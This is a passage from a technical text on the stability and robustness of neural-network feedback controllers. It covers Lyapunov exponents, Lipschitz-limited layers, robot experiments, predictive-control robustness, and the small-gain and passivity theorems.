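λ = lim (1/t) ln(‖δ(t)‖ / ‖δ(0)‖)

where δ(0) first shrinks towards zero and t then grows without limit. In the loop x(k+1) = a x(k), each step multiplies the difference by a, so λ = ln |a|. A multiplier of 0.5 gives −0.69, and one of 1.02 gives 0.02. If λ is positive, its reciprocal is the Lyapunov time, the number of steps in which a small difference grows by a factor of about 2.7. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, describe it as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless.

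A simulation cannot follow an infinitely small difference for an infinite time, and a small finite difference stops growing once it is as large as the plant's whole range of motion. The usual remedy, which Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published in 1980, is to shrink the difference back to its original size at regular intervals and average the logarithms of its growth over those intervals.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this method to 63 trained controllers, one for each combination of three reinforcement learning algorithms, seven simulated tasks and three random seeds. Two of the algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3, learn from recorded interactions with the plant. The third, Dreamer V3, also learns a model of the plant and improves its controller on predicted trajectories. The tasks were to move a point mass to a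 target, balance a pole on a cart, swing that pole up, make a two-legged walker stand, make it walk, make it run, and make a two-legged "cheetah" run.

For each controller, Young and Pugeault ran 1,000-step simulations from 20 starting states, tracking one perturbation of size 0.0001 for each dimension of the state. Every 10 steps, they rescaled the perturbations and made them perpendicular again, because otherwise they would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth. This gives one exponent per dimension. The largest is λ, and their sum is the growth rate of a small volume of states. If λ is positive and the sum is negative, nearby runs separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region, and Young and Pugeault call the loop chaotic.

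A baseline controller that takes no action gave exponents of zero on every task. A zero exponent means that a small difference neither grows nor shrinks exponentially. For example, a resting cart placed a millimetre further along its rail stays a millimetre away. A plant with a zero exponent can still fail its task, as a walker does when it receives no commands, falls over and lies still.

With SAC and TD3, the exponents were negative for the point mass and both cart-pole tasks. Dreamer V3 produced weak chaos on those three tasks, and the state circled inside a high-reward region instead of settling. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic loops. In one example with SAC, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after 50 steps and large differences in total reward.

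They then tried to reduce the chaos in Dreamer V3. Its learned model is random, so it can predict different futures from the same state. The modified algorithm draws three predictions and adds their spread to the training loss, which favours commands that keep the futures close together. The table shows the average exponent and total reward (out of a possible 1,000) with and without this term.

| Task | λ without | λ with | Reward without | Reward with |
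|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Cart-pole balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

The Lyapunov exponent fell in six tasks, but only the point mass became stable. In the walking task, the Lyapunov time rose from 6.2 to 7.1 steps, a small gain in predictability.

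Young and Pugeault also added random noise to every reading in six of the tasks. The modified controllers earned more reward than the originals in four tasks and about the same in the other two. These gains did not match the changes in the exponents. Reward improved in swing-up, where the exponent had risen, but not in standing, where it had fallen the most. One reason may be that the exponent describes the effect of a single, very small change of state, while sensor noise enters at every step and has a finite size.

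### What a positive exponent does not show

Two runs can separate exponentially while both do the task well. A robot with a perfectly regular gait has a Lyapunov exponent of zero or below, because a run that starts slightly late doesn't fall further behind. If the length and timing of each step depend sensitively on the step before, the exponent is positive. Eventually one run has its left foot forward when the other has its right, but neither robot has to fall or slow down.

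The logistic map, a textbook example that Rudd-Jones and colleagues use, has the same property. Under the rule s(k+1) = 4 s(k) (1 − s(k)), a value that starts between 0 and 1 stays in that interval. The map's Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, about 0.69, so a difference of 0.0001 grows to the width of the interval in about 13 steps. The long-run average is still one half for almost every starting point.

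In a follow-up paper, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) trace the chaos partly to the reward. For a simulated humanoid that has to walk, the reward depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso, so the controller isn't rewarded for bringing the arms and legs back to the same path after a disturbance. To address this, they record 128 runs of the trained controller, choose the one with the highest reward, and train the controller again, rewarding it for following that run in every measured quantity.

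With SAC, this reduced the humanoid's exponent during walking from 0.19 to 0.003 and slightly raised the reward, from 920 to 940. In one example, the original controller fell and the retrained one, from the same start, did not, so some of the original chaos did affect the outcome. With PPO the effect was less consistent, and the exponent for the walker's walking task rose slightly, from 0.046 to 0.053.

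The PPO results also include very low exponents for controllers that failed. On the humanoid walking task, PPO's exponent was 0.012, far below SAC's 0.19, because the humanoid had collapsed and its motion was easy to predict. PPO's reward on that task was 28 out of 1,000.

The Lyapunov exponent can be negative even when the equilibrium is unstable. In the loop with the tanh network from the previous section, the state ends up alternating between about 0.0026 and −0.0026. The slope of the loop's map at those two states is about −0.3, so nearby runs converge to the oscillation and the exponent is ln 0.3, or about −1.2. At the equilibrium, however, small differences grow by a factor of 1.5 per step. An engineer therefore has to examine the motion as well as the exponent, and measure whatever counts as failure, such as falls or tracking error.

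### Layers that limit the slope by construction

A designer can build the network from layers whose slope cannot exceed 1, instead of measuring the slope after training. The slope of the whole network then cannot exceed 1 either, and multiplying both the input and the output by √L gives a network with slope at most L. Barbara and colleagues compared four types of layer. Each is an unconstrained parametrisation, meaning the layer satisfies the limit whatever values its trainable parameters take, so ordinary training methods work unmodified.

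Spectral normalisation divides a trainable matrix by its spectral norm. To estimate the norm, a program repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and rescales the result, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. The weakness of this method is that it shrinks every direction by the same factor. A matrix that stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.2 ends up with factors of 1 and 0.1, so a signal that lies along the weaker direction in two successive layers loses 99% of its size.

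An almost-orthogonal (AOL) layer rescales the columns of the matrix separately, and training tends to bring all the stretch factors close to 1. A Cayley layer makes them exactly 1. It starts from any square matrix P, forms S = P − Pᵀ and computes

W = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹

Because Sᵀ = −S, the product WᵀW is the identity, so W preserves the length of every vector. For example, if S has off-diagonal entries 0.5 and −0.5, W is a rotation by 53 degrees.

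The fourth type, the Sandwich layer, includes the activation function σ in the limit:

g(x) = √2 Aᵀ Ψ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹ B x + b), with A Aᵀ + B Bᵀ = I

Here Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. With one input and one unit, A and B are numbers with A² + B² = 1, and the slope of the layer is 2AB times the slope of σ. Since 2AB is at most A² + B², the slope is at most 1.

The general proof is nearly as short. Let Δ be a change in the input, D the diagonal matrix of activation slopes between the two inputs, and q = DBΔ. The two copies of Ψ cancel, and the output changes by 2Aᵀq. Then

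‖2Aᵀq‖² = 4‖q‖² − 4‖Bᵀq‖² ≤ 4qᵀBΔ − 4‖Bᵀq‖² = ‖Δ‖² − ‖Δ − 2Bᵀq‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖²

The first inequality holds because the entries of D lie between 0 and 1. Individual weight matrices in a Sandwich layer may have norms above 1 as long as the whole layer does not amplify, so the network can represent more functions under the same slope limit. Recurrent equilibrium networks extend the idea to controllers with memory.

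### Slope limits on a pendulum and in Pong

Barbara and colleagues compared ordinary networks with Sandwich networks on the pendulum swing-up task of the previous section, training ten of each kind with PPO. The ordinary network scored −153 and a Sandwich network with its slope limited to L = 4 scored −157, where the perfect reward is zero. When they delayed the readings by two samples, or 0.1 seconds, only the slope-limited network could still hold the pendulum upright. They also used an optimiser to compute a worst-case perturbation of size 0.11 through the simulator. Again, only the slope-limited network kept the pendulum upright, though with slight oscillations.

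Lowering the slope limit made the controller more tolerant of delay and perturbations, down to a point. With L = 3, the controller performed worse even without delay or perturbations. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to jumps in the optimal control law, which a very smooth network cannot approximate.

The experiment compared layer types on the video game Pong, in which the controller sees the screen and moves a paddle. Scores range from −21 to 21. The table gives averages over four training runs with 20 games each. The measured slope is a lower bound found by gradient search. The last column gives the smallest worst-case image change that made the controller lose.

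| Layer type and limit L | Measured slope | Score | Smallest losing change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no limit | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation, 10 | 2.8 | −19.4 | – |
| AOL, 10 | 3.0 | −16.9 | – |
| Cayley, 10 | 9.0 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich, 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Spectral normalisation, 60 | 24.7 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, 60 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 58.1 |

With a slope limit of 10, the networks with spectral normalisation or AOL layers reached less than a third of that limit and lost nearly every point. The Cayley network came closest to the limit, but the Sandwich network had a better score and better tolerance.

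The two networks with a limit of 60 have similar measured slopes, but one tolerates perturbations six times as large as the other does. The spectrally normalised network with this limit is less robust than the ordinary network, whose slope is at least 12 times as high. This normalised network barely wins undisturbed games, so a small perturbation is enough to make it lose. A low slope limits how far a perturbation moves the command, but the controller also needs a margin between its normal performance and failure.

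### Why a small slope is neither necessary nor sufficient

A slope limit restricts the controller alone, while stability depends on the controller and plant together. If the plant is stable without control, a small slope can be enough. Take x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + 0.1 u(k), and any controller, however nonlinear, with output zero at x = 0 and slope at most L. Then

|x(k+1)| ≤ (0.5 + 0.1 L) |x(k)|

and every deviation shrinks if L < 5. This is a case of the small-gain theorem, which guarantees stability when the plant's gain times the controller's gain is below 1. The plant's gain here is 0.1 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

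The falling pole has no finite gain of this kind, because its deviations grow even with no input. A controller that always outputs zero has zero slope and is insensitive to measurement errors, but it lets the pole fall. As the delay table shows, the loop needs a gain above 0.25, so imposing L = 0.2 excludes every controller that could work. For a pendulum driven at its hinge, gravity sets the minimum slope. Near the upright position, gravity pulls the pendulum away with a torque of m g l per radian of lean, and the motor's opposing torque must increase more steeply than that. With a one-kilogram mass half a metre from the hinge, the minimum is 4.9 newton metres per radian.

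The Lipschitz constant also does not depend on the sign of the response. The laws u = −0.75x and u = 0.75x have the same constant, but on the falling pole the first gives a multiplier of 0.5 and the second a multiplier of 2.

Stability also does not require a small slope. If the motor in the previous section's example were a hundred times weaker, so that x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.001 u(k), any law u = −sx with s between 0 and 2,000 would stabilise the plant, and with a slope of 5 a deviation would take about 140 steps to halve. Stability depends on the slope relative to the plant's response, so the controller's slope alone cannot guarantee even input-to-state stability, which bounds the eventual deviation by a function of the perturbation's size.

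### Results on robots

Since 2025, several groups have tested controllers with slope limits and related penalties on physical robots. In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) used TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid. Their network commanded the torques of 12 leg joints 250 times per second. In simulation, a controller can rely on abrupt torque changes that real motors cannot produce, which makes the robot vibrate.

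An earlier method penalises the slope at the states visited during training, but computing those slopes uses so much graphics memory that fewer simulations can run in parallel. Shin and colleagues replaced the penalty with spectral normalisation and found that it used less memory and performed comparably, both in simulation and on the robot. The conservatism that ruined the Pong controllers evidently did not ruin the walking controllers. Walking may need less slope than Pong, and the designers could also adjust the limit by scaling the last layer.

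In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura (2026) encountered the minimum gain in practice. They trained walking controllers for a smaller humanoid, the Unitree G1, and penalised slopes above 2.0. Lowering this limit led directly to instability.

Their controller also shows that the slope of a network can differ greatly from the stiffness of the loop. The network sends target positions to the joints, and a fixed inner controller turns them into torques. For a single joint with inner gain K_p, a network slope J and an output scale of 0.25, the torque changes with joint position at the rate

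K = K_p (1 − 0.25 J)

A network with slope zero does not change the joint stiffness set by the inner controller. A slope of 2 halves that stiffness, and a slope of −2 increases it by half. A tighter slope limit therefore cannot make the robot softer than the inner controller makes it, and He and Nakamura limit K directly instead.

When a 2.5-kilogram weight was dropped on a rope attached to the physical robot's hand, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a controller without the slope limit. In a stepping test on foam pads, rotational shaking was about half as large. However, the comparison controller was weak, because it was trained without the penalty on jerky commands and with its other smoothness rewards cut to a tenth.

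A single slope limit for all states and directions can be too restrictive. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, argue that no one constant suits every region of the input space, so a global limit can exclude the best controller. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about directions. Without noise, only the slope in the direction the state is moving affects how fast the command changes. Their method, CATS, therefore penalises only the difference between the commands at successive states, and gradually raises the penalty's weight during training.

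The penalty still reduces sensitivity to noise, but indirectly. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both their commands towards the command at that next state, and so towards each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference between the two commands is at most twice the penalty. Whether this bound covers measurement errors depends on how often nearby states share a next state, and that part of the argument is empirical.

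In simulations of five tasks with two learning algorithms, CATS reduced high-frequency changes in the command by 63% on average. On the three legged-robot tasks, it was the only one of six smoothing methods that never lowered the average reward. LipsNet++, which penalises slopes in all directions, reduced a hopping robot's reward from 2,658 to 1,878 with PPO, but raised a four-legged robot's reward with SAC.

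They also tested the controllers on a Franka robot arm, which had to hold its hand within 10 centimetres of a target for one second. In simulation, all the controllers managed this every time. On the physical arm, plain PPO oscillated and succeeded on 3 of 36 targets, while CATS succeeded on 26. CAPS, an older method that penalises command differences both over time and between neighbouring states, succeeded on 18. The results were much closer when the arm had to place a cube, which did not require it to hold still. PPO succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, CATS in 5 and CAPS in 6.

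Another approach limits the robot's motion instead of the controller's slope. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) limits joint speed, acceleration, torque and how fast the commands change, with tighter limits for the arms than for the legs. During training, approaching or exceeding a limit makes the episode more likely to end early, after which the controller receives no further reward. In simulation, the commands to the arms changed at an average of 0.65 radians per second, compared with 1.76 for a controller trained with a slope penalty and 1.72 for one trained with smoothness rewards. All three controllers tracked velocity with about the same accuracy.

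Panchal and colleagues ran their controller on a physical G1 robot, where it changed its arm commands 2.5 times more slowly than the controller with smoothness rewards. It also carried a 1.2-kilogram load across grass, gravel and slopes without help, while an operator had to step in during the comparison runs. They did not run the slope-penalised controller on the robot.

These experiments strengthen the practical case for smooth controllers, since a network that oscillates on hardware can become usable when training penalises abrupt commands. However, none of them proves that a loop returns to its equilibrium. Only one group lowered its slope limit as far as it would go, and its loop lost stability.

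## Choosing which stability property to guarantee

A loop that is provably stable with exact readings may behave badly when the readings are slightly wrong. Before looking for a proof, a designer has to decide what the loop should do under a measurement perturbation v. The table compares five properties by what they guarantee under v. Some limit a signal's peak, the largest size it reaches, and others limit its energy, the integral of its squared size over time. Below, |v| is the size of v at one moment and ‖v‖ is the square root of its energy.

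| Property | Guarantee when readings are off by v | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic stability | None; the state returns to equilibrium if v is zero | Any effect of v |
| Input-to-state stability | A bound on the state's eventual deviation that depends on the peak of v | Tight bounds for short, high spikes |
| Finite L2 gain γ | Output has root energy of at most γ‖v‖, plus a constant | Peaks, and states that the output does not reveal |
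| Passivity | Stored energy rises by no more than the input delivers | The size of the output, unless there is also a margin ε |
| Finite incremental L2 gain γ | Changing v changes the output by at most γ times as much, in root energy | Peaks, and states that the output does not reveal |

### How much error a Lyapunov function tolerates

Suppose a designer has a Lyapunov function V for the unperturbed loop ẋ = f(x, π(s(x))), and V falls at the rate W(x):

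∇V(x) · f(x, π(s(x))) = −W(x)

Here ∇V is the gradient of V, and W is positive away from the equilibrium. Now let the controller read s(x) + v. If its slope is at most L, the command changes by at most L|v|. If a unit change in the command changes ẋ by at most M, then

dV/dt ≤ −W(x) + |∇V(x)| M L |v|

and V still falls as long as

|v| < W(x) / (|∇V(x)| M L)

A steeper controller can tolerate larger errors even though L is in the denominator, because W also depends on the controller. For example, the plant ẋ = x + u with u = −Ky and V = x²/2 gives W = (K − 1)x², and the loop tolerates errors up to (K − 1)|x|/K. This limit is |x|/3 for K = 1.5 and 9|x|/10 for K = 10.

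Slope uses up the margin when it contributes nothing to W. Suppose this plant has two sensors for x and a network computes

u = −2y₁ − c(y₁ − y₂)

If the sensors always agree in the training data, the data do not constrain c. The unperturbed loop is the same for every c, with W = x². The slope of the command with respect to the pair of readings is √((2 + c)² + c²). As c increases from 0 to 20, this slope rises from 2 to 29.7, so the tolerance drops from half of |x| to 3.4% of |x|. The worst combination of sensor errors attains this limit.

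In a sampled loop, a steep controller can also reduce W by overshooting. For the falling pole, x(k+1) = 1.25x(k) + u(k), with u = −K(x + v) and V = |x|, each step lowers V by (1 − |1.25 − K|)|x| without the perturbation, which adds back at most K|v|. The tolerance is 80% of |x| for K = 1.25, 67% for K = 0.75 and 12.5% for K = 2. The loops with K = 0.75 and K = 2 amplify a persistent reading error by factors of 1.5 and 8, the reciprocals of their tolerances.

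### From tolerance to input-to-state stability

If the tolerance grows without limit as |x| grows, a bounded perturbation can stop V from falling only near the equilibrium. The state then ends up in a region whose size depends on the perturbation. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, defines input-to-state stability by a bound that holds for every starting state and every bounded v:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(peak of v)

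The function β describes the effect of the starting state and shrinks to zero with time. The function γ is zero at zero and increases with the peak. Sontag reports that a loop has this property exactly when it has a smooth Lyapunov function with

dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|v|)

where V and the functions α and σ grow without limit. For ẋ = x − 2(x + v), the choice V = x²/2 gives dV/dt ≤ −x²/2 + 2v². The property also helps when the controller works with an estimated state. The estimation error plays the part of v, and if it dies out, so does the plant's deviation.

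Asymptotic stability does not imply this property, even when every starting state returns to the equilibrium. Sontag's example is the plant ẋ = x + (x² + 1)u with the law u = −2x/(x² + 1), which gives ẋ = −x. If an error d enters the command, the loop becomes

ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)d

With d = 1, the state reaches infinity in finite time. Even the fading error d = 1/√(2t + 2) drives the state from √2 to infinity, along x = √(2t + 2). This happens because the plant's sensitivity M is x² + 1, so the tolerance formula gives a tolerated command error of |x|/(x² + 1), which never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as the state moves far from the origin.

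Adding −x to the control law fixes the problem. The equation becomes ẋ = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d, and the size of the error d that the loop can tolerate now grows without limit as |x| grows. The new law is also steeper near zero, with a slope of magnitude 3 instead of 2.

### Stable loops with no margin

A controller whose command jumps has no finite slope L, so the formula gives no guarantee, although the controller may still tolerate input errors well. For example, under the bang-bang law for ẋ = u, a reading error of up to 0.01 can reverse the command only when the state is within 0.01 of zero, so the state ends up within about that distance of zero.

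Sontag describes a discontinuous control law that tolerates no measurement error. A point moves round a circle towards a target at the bottom, clockwise from the right half and anticlockwise from the left. If the point is just left of the top but is measured as just right of it, the controller moves it clockwise, back up to the top. Repeated errors of this kind can keep the point near the top indefinitely, and they can be arbitrarily small if the controller samples fast enough.

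The bang-bang law has a smooth Lyapunov function, x²/2, but the circle can't have one, because any smooth function on it has a highest point with zero slope, where no motion can make the function decrease at a positive rate. A control-Lyapunov function is one that some available command can make decrease from every state except the equilibrium. Ledyaev and Sontag proved that, in general, a plant has a feedback law that tolerates small reading and command errors at arbitrarily fast sampling if and only if it has a continuously differentiable control-Lyapunov function.

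The reason is that the controller, given the false reading x + v, outputs a command that makes V fall at x + v. If the gradient of V is continuous, the same command also makes V fall at the nearby true state x. This argument does not require the controller to be continuous.

Predictive controllers can also have zero margin, as Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004) showed in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*. An earlier conference paper by the same four researchers, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), traces the problem to limits on the state, or to short planning horizons combined with a condition on where the plan must end. A plant with two state variables and a command between 0 and 1 shows how the short horizon does it:

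x₁(k+1) = (1 − u) x₁, x₂(k+1) = |x| u, where |x| = √(x₁² + x₂²)

The controller plans two steps ahead, requires the plan to end at zero, and minimises the sum of squared distances from zero. If x₁ is not zero, the only plan that ends at zero is u = 1 followed by u = 0. The first command sets x₁ to zero and x₂ to |x|, and the second sets x₂ to zero. If x₁ is zero, the plan with the smallest sum starts with u = 0. Every state therefore reaches zero within two steps.

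Suppose the reading of x₁ is off by a tiny constant. From the state (1, 1), the first command moves the plant to (0, √2). The reading of x₁ is not exactly zero, so the controller commands u = 1 again, and the plant stays at (0, √2) forever. In *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, Teel describes this kind of failure, in which arbitrarily small disturbances keep the state a fixed distance from the equilibrium.

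Planning three steps ahead removes the problem here. The cheapest plan then starts with

u = x₁² / (x₁² + |x|²)

which changes continuously away from zero. At (0, √2), a reading error of 0.01 now produces a command of 0.00005 instead of 1, and the next state is within 0.0001 of zero.

### What continuity restores

In *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) also credit the 2004 paper with showing that a stable predictive controller has some robustness if the plant model is continuous and either the control law or the optimal cost is continuous. Predictive control with a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear limits is also robust.

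Feedforward networks with tanh or ReLU units are continuous and have a finite L. If such a network has a smooth Lyapunov function with W positive, the tolerance formula gives a positive number everywhere on a bounded region outside any small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. That number may be too small to be useful, because the network can still be very steep. For example, a network that approximates a jump from −1 to 1 with a ramp 0.002 wide has a slope of 1,000 on the ramp.

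Continuity is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. *Nonlinear model predictive control* (Rawlings, 2025) gives an argument that does not require it. The cost of a fixed plan changes continuously with the state, even where the optimal cost jumps. After a small error, the rest of the previous plan therefore has nearly the predicted cost, and the new optimal plan's cost can be no higher than that of the rest of the previous plan. The optimal cost can thus serve as a Lyapunov function for input-to-state stability.

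The argument works only if the old plan is still permitted after the error. In the two-step example it isn't, because the plan no longer ends exactly at zero when it starts from the disturbed state. Allan and colleagues avoid this by letting plans end anywhere in a small region where a known controller moves the state inwards, and by replacing hard limits on the state with penalties.

Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, prove robustness in a harder case, where the plan must end exactly at zero. The command u adds u to one state variable and u³ to the other, and the controller plans three steps. Its optimal cost jumps across the curve x₂ = x₁³/9. But after one step, the state is at a point from which two more steps can reach zero, and for positive x₁ all such points have x₂ ≥ x₁³/4. At x₁ = 1, the jump is at x₂ ≈ 0.11 and the nearest of these points is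 at x₂ = 0.25. This gap closes towards the equilibrium, but the jump in cost also shrinks to zero there, so small errors remain harmless.

For some tasks, no memoryless controller has a good robustness margin. *Hybrid MPC* (Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues, 2007) studies a vehicle that can move a distance δ in any direction per sampling period. If the vehicle has a single target, a simple continuous control law tolerates measurement errors of up to half the distance to the target, however fast it samples. If the vehicle may go to either of two targets, some boundary must separate the starting points that lead to one from those that lead to the other.

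A vehicle near this boundary is within δ of a point on the other side. If the vehicle's position is read as that point, it receives the command for that point, and Tuna and colleagues prove that it remains within δ of the boundary. Reading errors smaller than δ can therefore keep the vehicle from reaching either target. At 1 metre per second and 50 samples per second, δ is 2 centimetres, and at 1,000 samples per second it is 1 millimetre. Driving round an obstacle poses the same problem, because the vehicle must choose a side.

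They add memory to the controller, which stores its last plan and abandons it only if a new plan's objective value is lower by a set factor. A small measurement error near the boundary therefore no longer reverses the decision. Sontag suggests a simpler version for the circle, which is to keep moving in the chosen direction for a minimum time before reading the sensor again.

### Storage functions and supply rates

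A Lyapunov function for the closed loop requires a model of the plant and controller together. Dissipativity lets a designer analyse them separately. A system with input w and output z is dissipative if it has a storage function S ≥ 0 that satisfies

dS/dt ≤ supply rate(w, z)

for every input. The choice of supply rate determines the property:

| Property | Supply rate |
|---|---|
| Passive | w·z |
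| Output strictly passive with margin ε | w·z − ε\|z\|² |
| L2 gain at most γ | ½(γ²\|w\|² − \|z\|²) |

Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate use the same definitions, taken from a textbook by van der Schaft, but their preprint omits the squares, which the energy bounds need. Integrating the last row over time gives

‖z‖² ≤ γ²‖w‖² + 2S(0)

so the root energy of the output is at most γ‖w‖ plus a constant set by the starting state. Output strict passivity implies a gain of this kind. Because w·z is at most |w|²/(2ε) + ε|z|²/2, integrating the middle row gives ‖z‖² ≤ ‖w‖²/ε² + 2S(0)/ε, which is a gain of at most 1/ε.

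Passivity without a margin does not guarantee a finite gain. A mass on a frictionless spring is passive from force to velocity because its energy rises by exactly the work the force does. But a small force in time with its natural oscillation makes it swing further in every cycle. Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2024) also warn in *Neural Distributed Controllers with Port-Hamiltonian Structures* that a merely passive closed loop may become unstable in contact with an unknown passive environment.

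An ordinary gain bounds the size of a controller's output relative to the size of its input, but not how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. For example, the controller u = y sin(100y) has gain 1 because |u| never exceeds |y|, yet when y moves from 0.958 to 0.990, u swings from 0.96 to −0.99. An incremental gain limits such swings by bounding the difference between two outputs relative to the difference between their inputs. For a memoryless controller, the incremental gain equals the Lipschitz constant. It is harder to guarantee for a controller with memory, and some constructions that guarantee an ordinary gain do not guarantee an incremental one.

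Supply rates can also be more general. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, train networks to represent the plant's storage function V and supply rate, and check the required inequalities with a verifier. With one state variable and one command, the rate is ax² + 2bxu + ru² with r > 0, where a, b and r may depend on x. The controller is u = −(b/r)x. Completing the square gives

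dV/dt ≤ −cx² + r(u + (b/r)x)², where c = b²/r − a

The training and verification ensure that c is positive, so V falls when the controller applies its intended command. Wang and colleagues derive asymptotic stability for an exactly measured state. Their inequality holds for every command in the verified range, so it also shows how much reading error is tolerable. If the error changes the command by at most L|v|, V still falls as long as rL²v² < cx².

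### The small-gain theorem

Let the controller have gain γ_c from reading to command and the plant gain γ_p from command to measurement, with constants b_c and b_p for their starting states. The theorem states that if γ_c γ_p < 1, the closed loop has a finite gain from v to u. The proof starts from the two bounds

‖u‖ ≤ γ_c (‖y‖ + ‖v‖) + b_c, ‖y‖ ≤ γ_p ‖u‖ + b_p

Substituting the bound on ‖y‖ into the bound on ‖u‖ and collecting terms gives

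‖u‖ ≤ (γ_c ‖v‖ + γ_c b_p + b_c) / (1 − γ_c γ_p)

The calculation applies to any finite time interval on which the signals have finite energy. The result doesn't depend on the interval's length, so it also holds over unlimited time.

The previous section's plant, x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.1u(k), has γ_p = 0.2 when sums over steps replace the integrals. A controller with slope 4 gives a product of 0.8, so the theorem bounds the gain from v to u by 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20. The law u = 4(x + v), whose feedback pushes the state away from zero, reaches this bound when the error v is constant. With u = −4(x + v), the true gain is 5.5. The theorem gives both laws the same bound because it uses the size of the controller's slope and ignores its sign.

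Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate give the closed-loop gain as the product γ_c γ_p, which is a misprint. In the same example, with the wrong-way law, that product is 0.8, but the gain from v to y is 4.

### The passivity theorem

Passivity takes account of the sign. Suppose the plant is passive from u to y with storage S_p. Let the controller be output strictly passive with margin ε and storage S_c, and let it receive y + v and produce z. The command is u = −z. Then

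dS_p/dt ≤ u·y = −z·y

dS_c/dt ≤ z·(y + v) − ε|z|²

Adding the two inequalities cancels z·y, the energy that the plant and controller exchange:

d(S_p + S_c)/dt ≤ z·v − ε|z|² ≤ |v|²/(2ε) − ε|z|²/2

Integrating, and using |u| = |z|, gives

‖u‖² ≤ ‖v‖²/ε² + (2/ε)(S_p(0) + S_c(0))

The gain from measurement perturbation to command is therefore at most 1/ε. The proof assumes nothing about the plant except that it is passive, so an error in a mass or a friction coefficient does not affect the bound as long as the plant remains passive. Port-Hamiltonian controllers can be constructed to have such a margin for any parameter values that training produces.

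A frictionless cart driven by a force u, with a sensor measuring its velocity y, is passive because its kinetic energy rises at the rate uy. A constant force accelerates the cart without limit, so it has no finite gain from force to velocity and the small-gain theorem doesn't apply. The controller u = −K(y + v), where v is the sensor error, has margin ε = 1/K, so the passivity theorem bounds the gain from v to u by K. This bound equals the controller's slope, and rapidly changing errors nearly attain it. Any positive K is allowed, provided the control is continuous and free of delay.

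However, passivity doesn't guarantee that the system settles at the right equilibrium. The driven pendulum is also passive, but a damping controller like this one makes it settle at the bottom instead of upright.

### What an energy bound leaves out

An energy bound doesn't limit a signal's peak. In the loop ẋ = x − 2(x + v), the gain from v to the command is 2. An error of 10 lasting 0.01 seconds and an error of 100 lasting 0.0001 seconds both have energy 1, so the energy bound on the command is the same for both. But if the plant starts at rest at zero, the command jumps to a magnitude of 20 with the first error and 200 with the second. A real motor may saturate at either value.

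Input-to-state stability has the opposite weakness, because its bound can be far too large when a perturbation is brief. For the same loop, it bounds the state by twice the peak of v, which is 20 for the error of size 10. That error moves the state by less than 0.2 because it is so short. Sontag describes a variant, integral input-to-state stability, that bounds the state by an integral over time of a function of the perturbation.

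Sensor noise never stops, so its total energy is infinite and a bound on total energy is uninformative. The inequality still holds up to any finite time T. Dividing it by T shows that, in the long run, the root-mean-square command is at most γ times the root-mean-square error. This bound still allows occasional large commands.

The bound also covers only the chosen output. The cart controller reads only velocity, so nothing in the loop corrects the position. If the velocity reading is too high by 0.01 metres per second, the cart settles at −0.01 metres per second and travels 36 metres in an hour, while the command tends to zero. Even perturbations with the same finite energy can displace the cart by very different distances. An error of 0.1 metres per second for 10 seconds displaces it by 1 metre, and an error of 0.01 metres per second for 1,000 seconds displaces it by 10 metres.

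This gap disappears if the output contains the whole state. Sontag reports that input-to-state stability is equivalent to an energy bound on the full state in which nonlinear functions may replace constant gains. If the output contains only part of the state, the designer must also show that the state cannot stay away from the equilibrium while the input and output remain zero. A hanging pendulum with a velocity sensor meets this condition near its lowest position, by LaSalle's argument, but the cart does not because it can rest anywhere on its rail.

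## Training a controller with a Lyapunov function and verifying both

The tolerance formula in the previous section needs a Lyapunov function V, but one is rarely known for a loop that contains a neural network. The usual remedy is to represent V with a second network and train it together with the controller. Training uses only finitely many states, so a verifier then checks the Lyapunov conditions at every state in a region.

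### Making V positive by construction

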